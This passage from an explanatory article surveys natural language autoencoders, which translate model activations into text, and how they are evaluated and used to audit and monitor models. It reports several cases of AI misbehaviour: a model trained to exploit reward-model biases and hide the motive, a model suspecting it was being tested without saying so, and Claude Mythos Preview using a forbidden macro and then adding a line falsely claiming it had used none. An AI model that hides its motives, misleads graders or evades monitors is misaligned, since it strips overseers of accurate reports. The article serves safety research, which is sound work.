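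Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful. It traces part of the problem to having the reconstructor produce a single best guess. Suppose the activity that fits one explanation is −1 or 1 equally often, while the activity that fits another follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so the verbalizer gets no reward for distinguishing them. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activity that fits an explanation. On three families of models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

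Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and used activity from several layers and positions. They tested whether explanations could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled it, or expose something it had made up. Results on every test improved early in training, but further training could make some worse. So a rising reconstruction score is not a reliable sign that a tool is getting better at the job people want it for.

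Checking claims against the input is a limited test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately, but explicitly does not test whether the claims describe what the model goes on to compute. The claims that are easiest to check may also be the least informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes tests on Qwen3.6-27B in which explanations revealed much of the content researchers were looking for, but nearly every explanation contained a claim that the context contradicted. The researchers had chosen many of the tasks because the prompt alone suggested what the model would be thinking, so a language model that read only the prompt also did well.

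### Finding what a model does not say

A better test uses knowledge that is absent from the input. In an auditing game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Its odd habits included putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with the new tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that had implanted the motive. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

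However, both halves of this autoencoder started as copies of the altered model, so the verbalizer already had the secret in its weights. It might have supplied the secret from there instead of reading it, as in the reversed experiment with invented people. One piece of evidence against this is that autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system, though they also started as copies of the altered model. Where the secret came from matters a great deal for working out what the model was representing at a particular moment, but it may not matter to an auditor, because either way the tool reveals something true about the model.

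Researchers often ask that second question about safety tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's explanations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. A translator could produce much the same pattern by recovering the text and classifying it as a likely test, whether or not Claude had done so.

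To check, the researchers added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activity in some runs and subtracted it in others. The explanations mentioned tests more often when the vector was added and less often when it was subtracted, so the verbalizer responds to the state as well as the text. But an added vector may be much easier to read than a suspicion the model forms by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

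None of these experiments involved a concept that people lack. The researchers raise the possibility that some information in a model's activity, such as the trigger for a backdoor, can't be put into words. Reconstruction training might leave such a concept out of the explanation, or it could reward the verbalizer for using a familiar word to stand for it, as long as the reconstructor learned the new usage. An explanation that used the word this way would look like an ordinary statement about diamonds or cameras.

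### Use in monitoring

Anthropic used these autoencoders when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched to Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Mythos Preview once used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code declaring that it had used none. The explanations described that line as a way to mislead a grader.

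In both cases people could treat the explanation as a lead and look for other evidence. Continuous monitoring leaves less time for that, and it also requires a lot of computation. An autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to explain each token, and the researchers found it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic nevertheless wants to make more use of models' internal activity in monitoring. One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December, Lindsey argued in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect the activity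 directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully understand networks and towards safety work that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also investigates unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and explaining that behaviour often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Researchers at Anthropic try to confirm the autoencoders' findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. This caution makes sense because the tools are most often wrong about specific claims. A monitor can be useful if it gets the general subject right, since a mention of tampering is a reason to investigate. But the owner of the SmartVault needs a specific claim to be correct, namely whether this particular camera is showing a real diamond.
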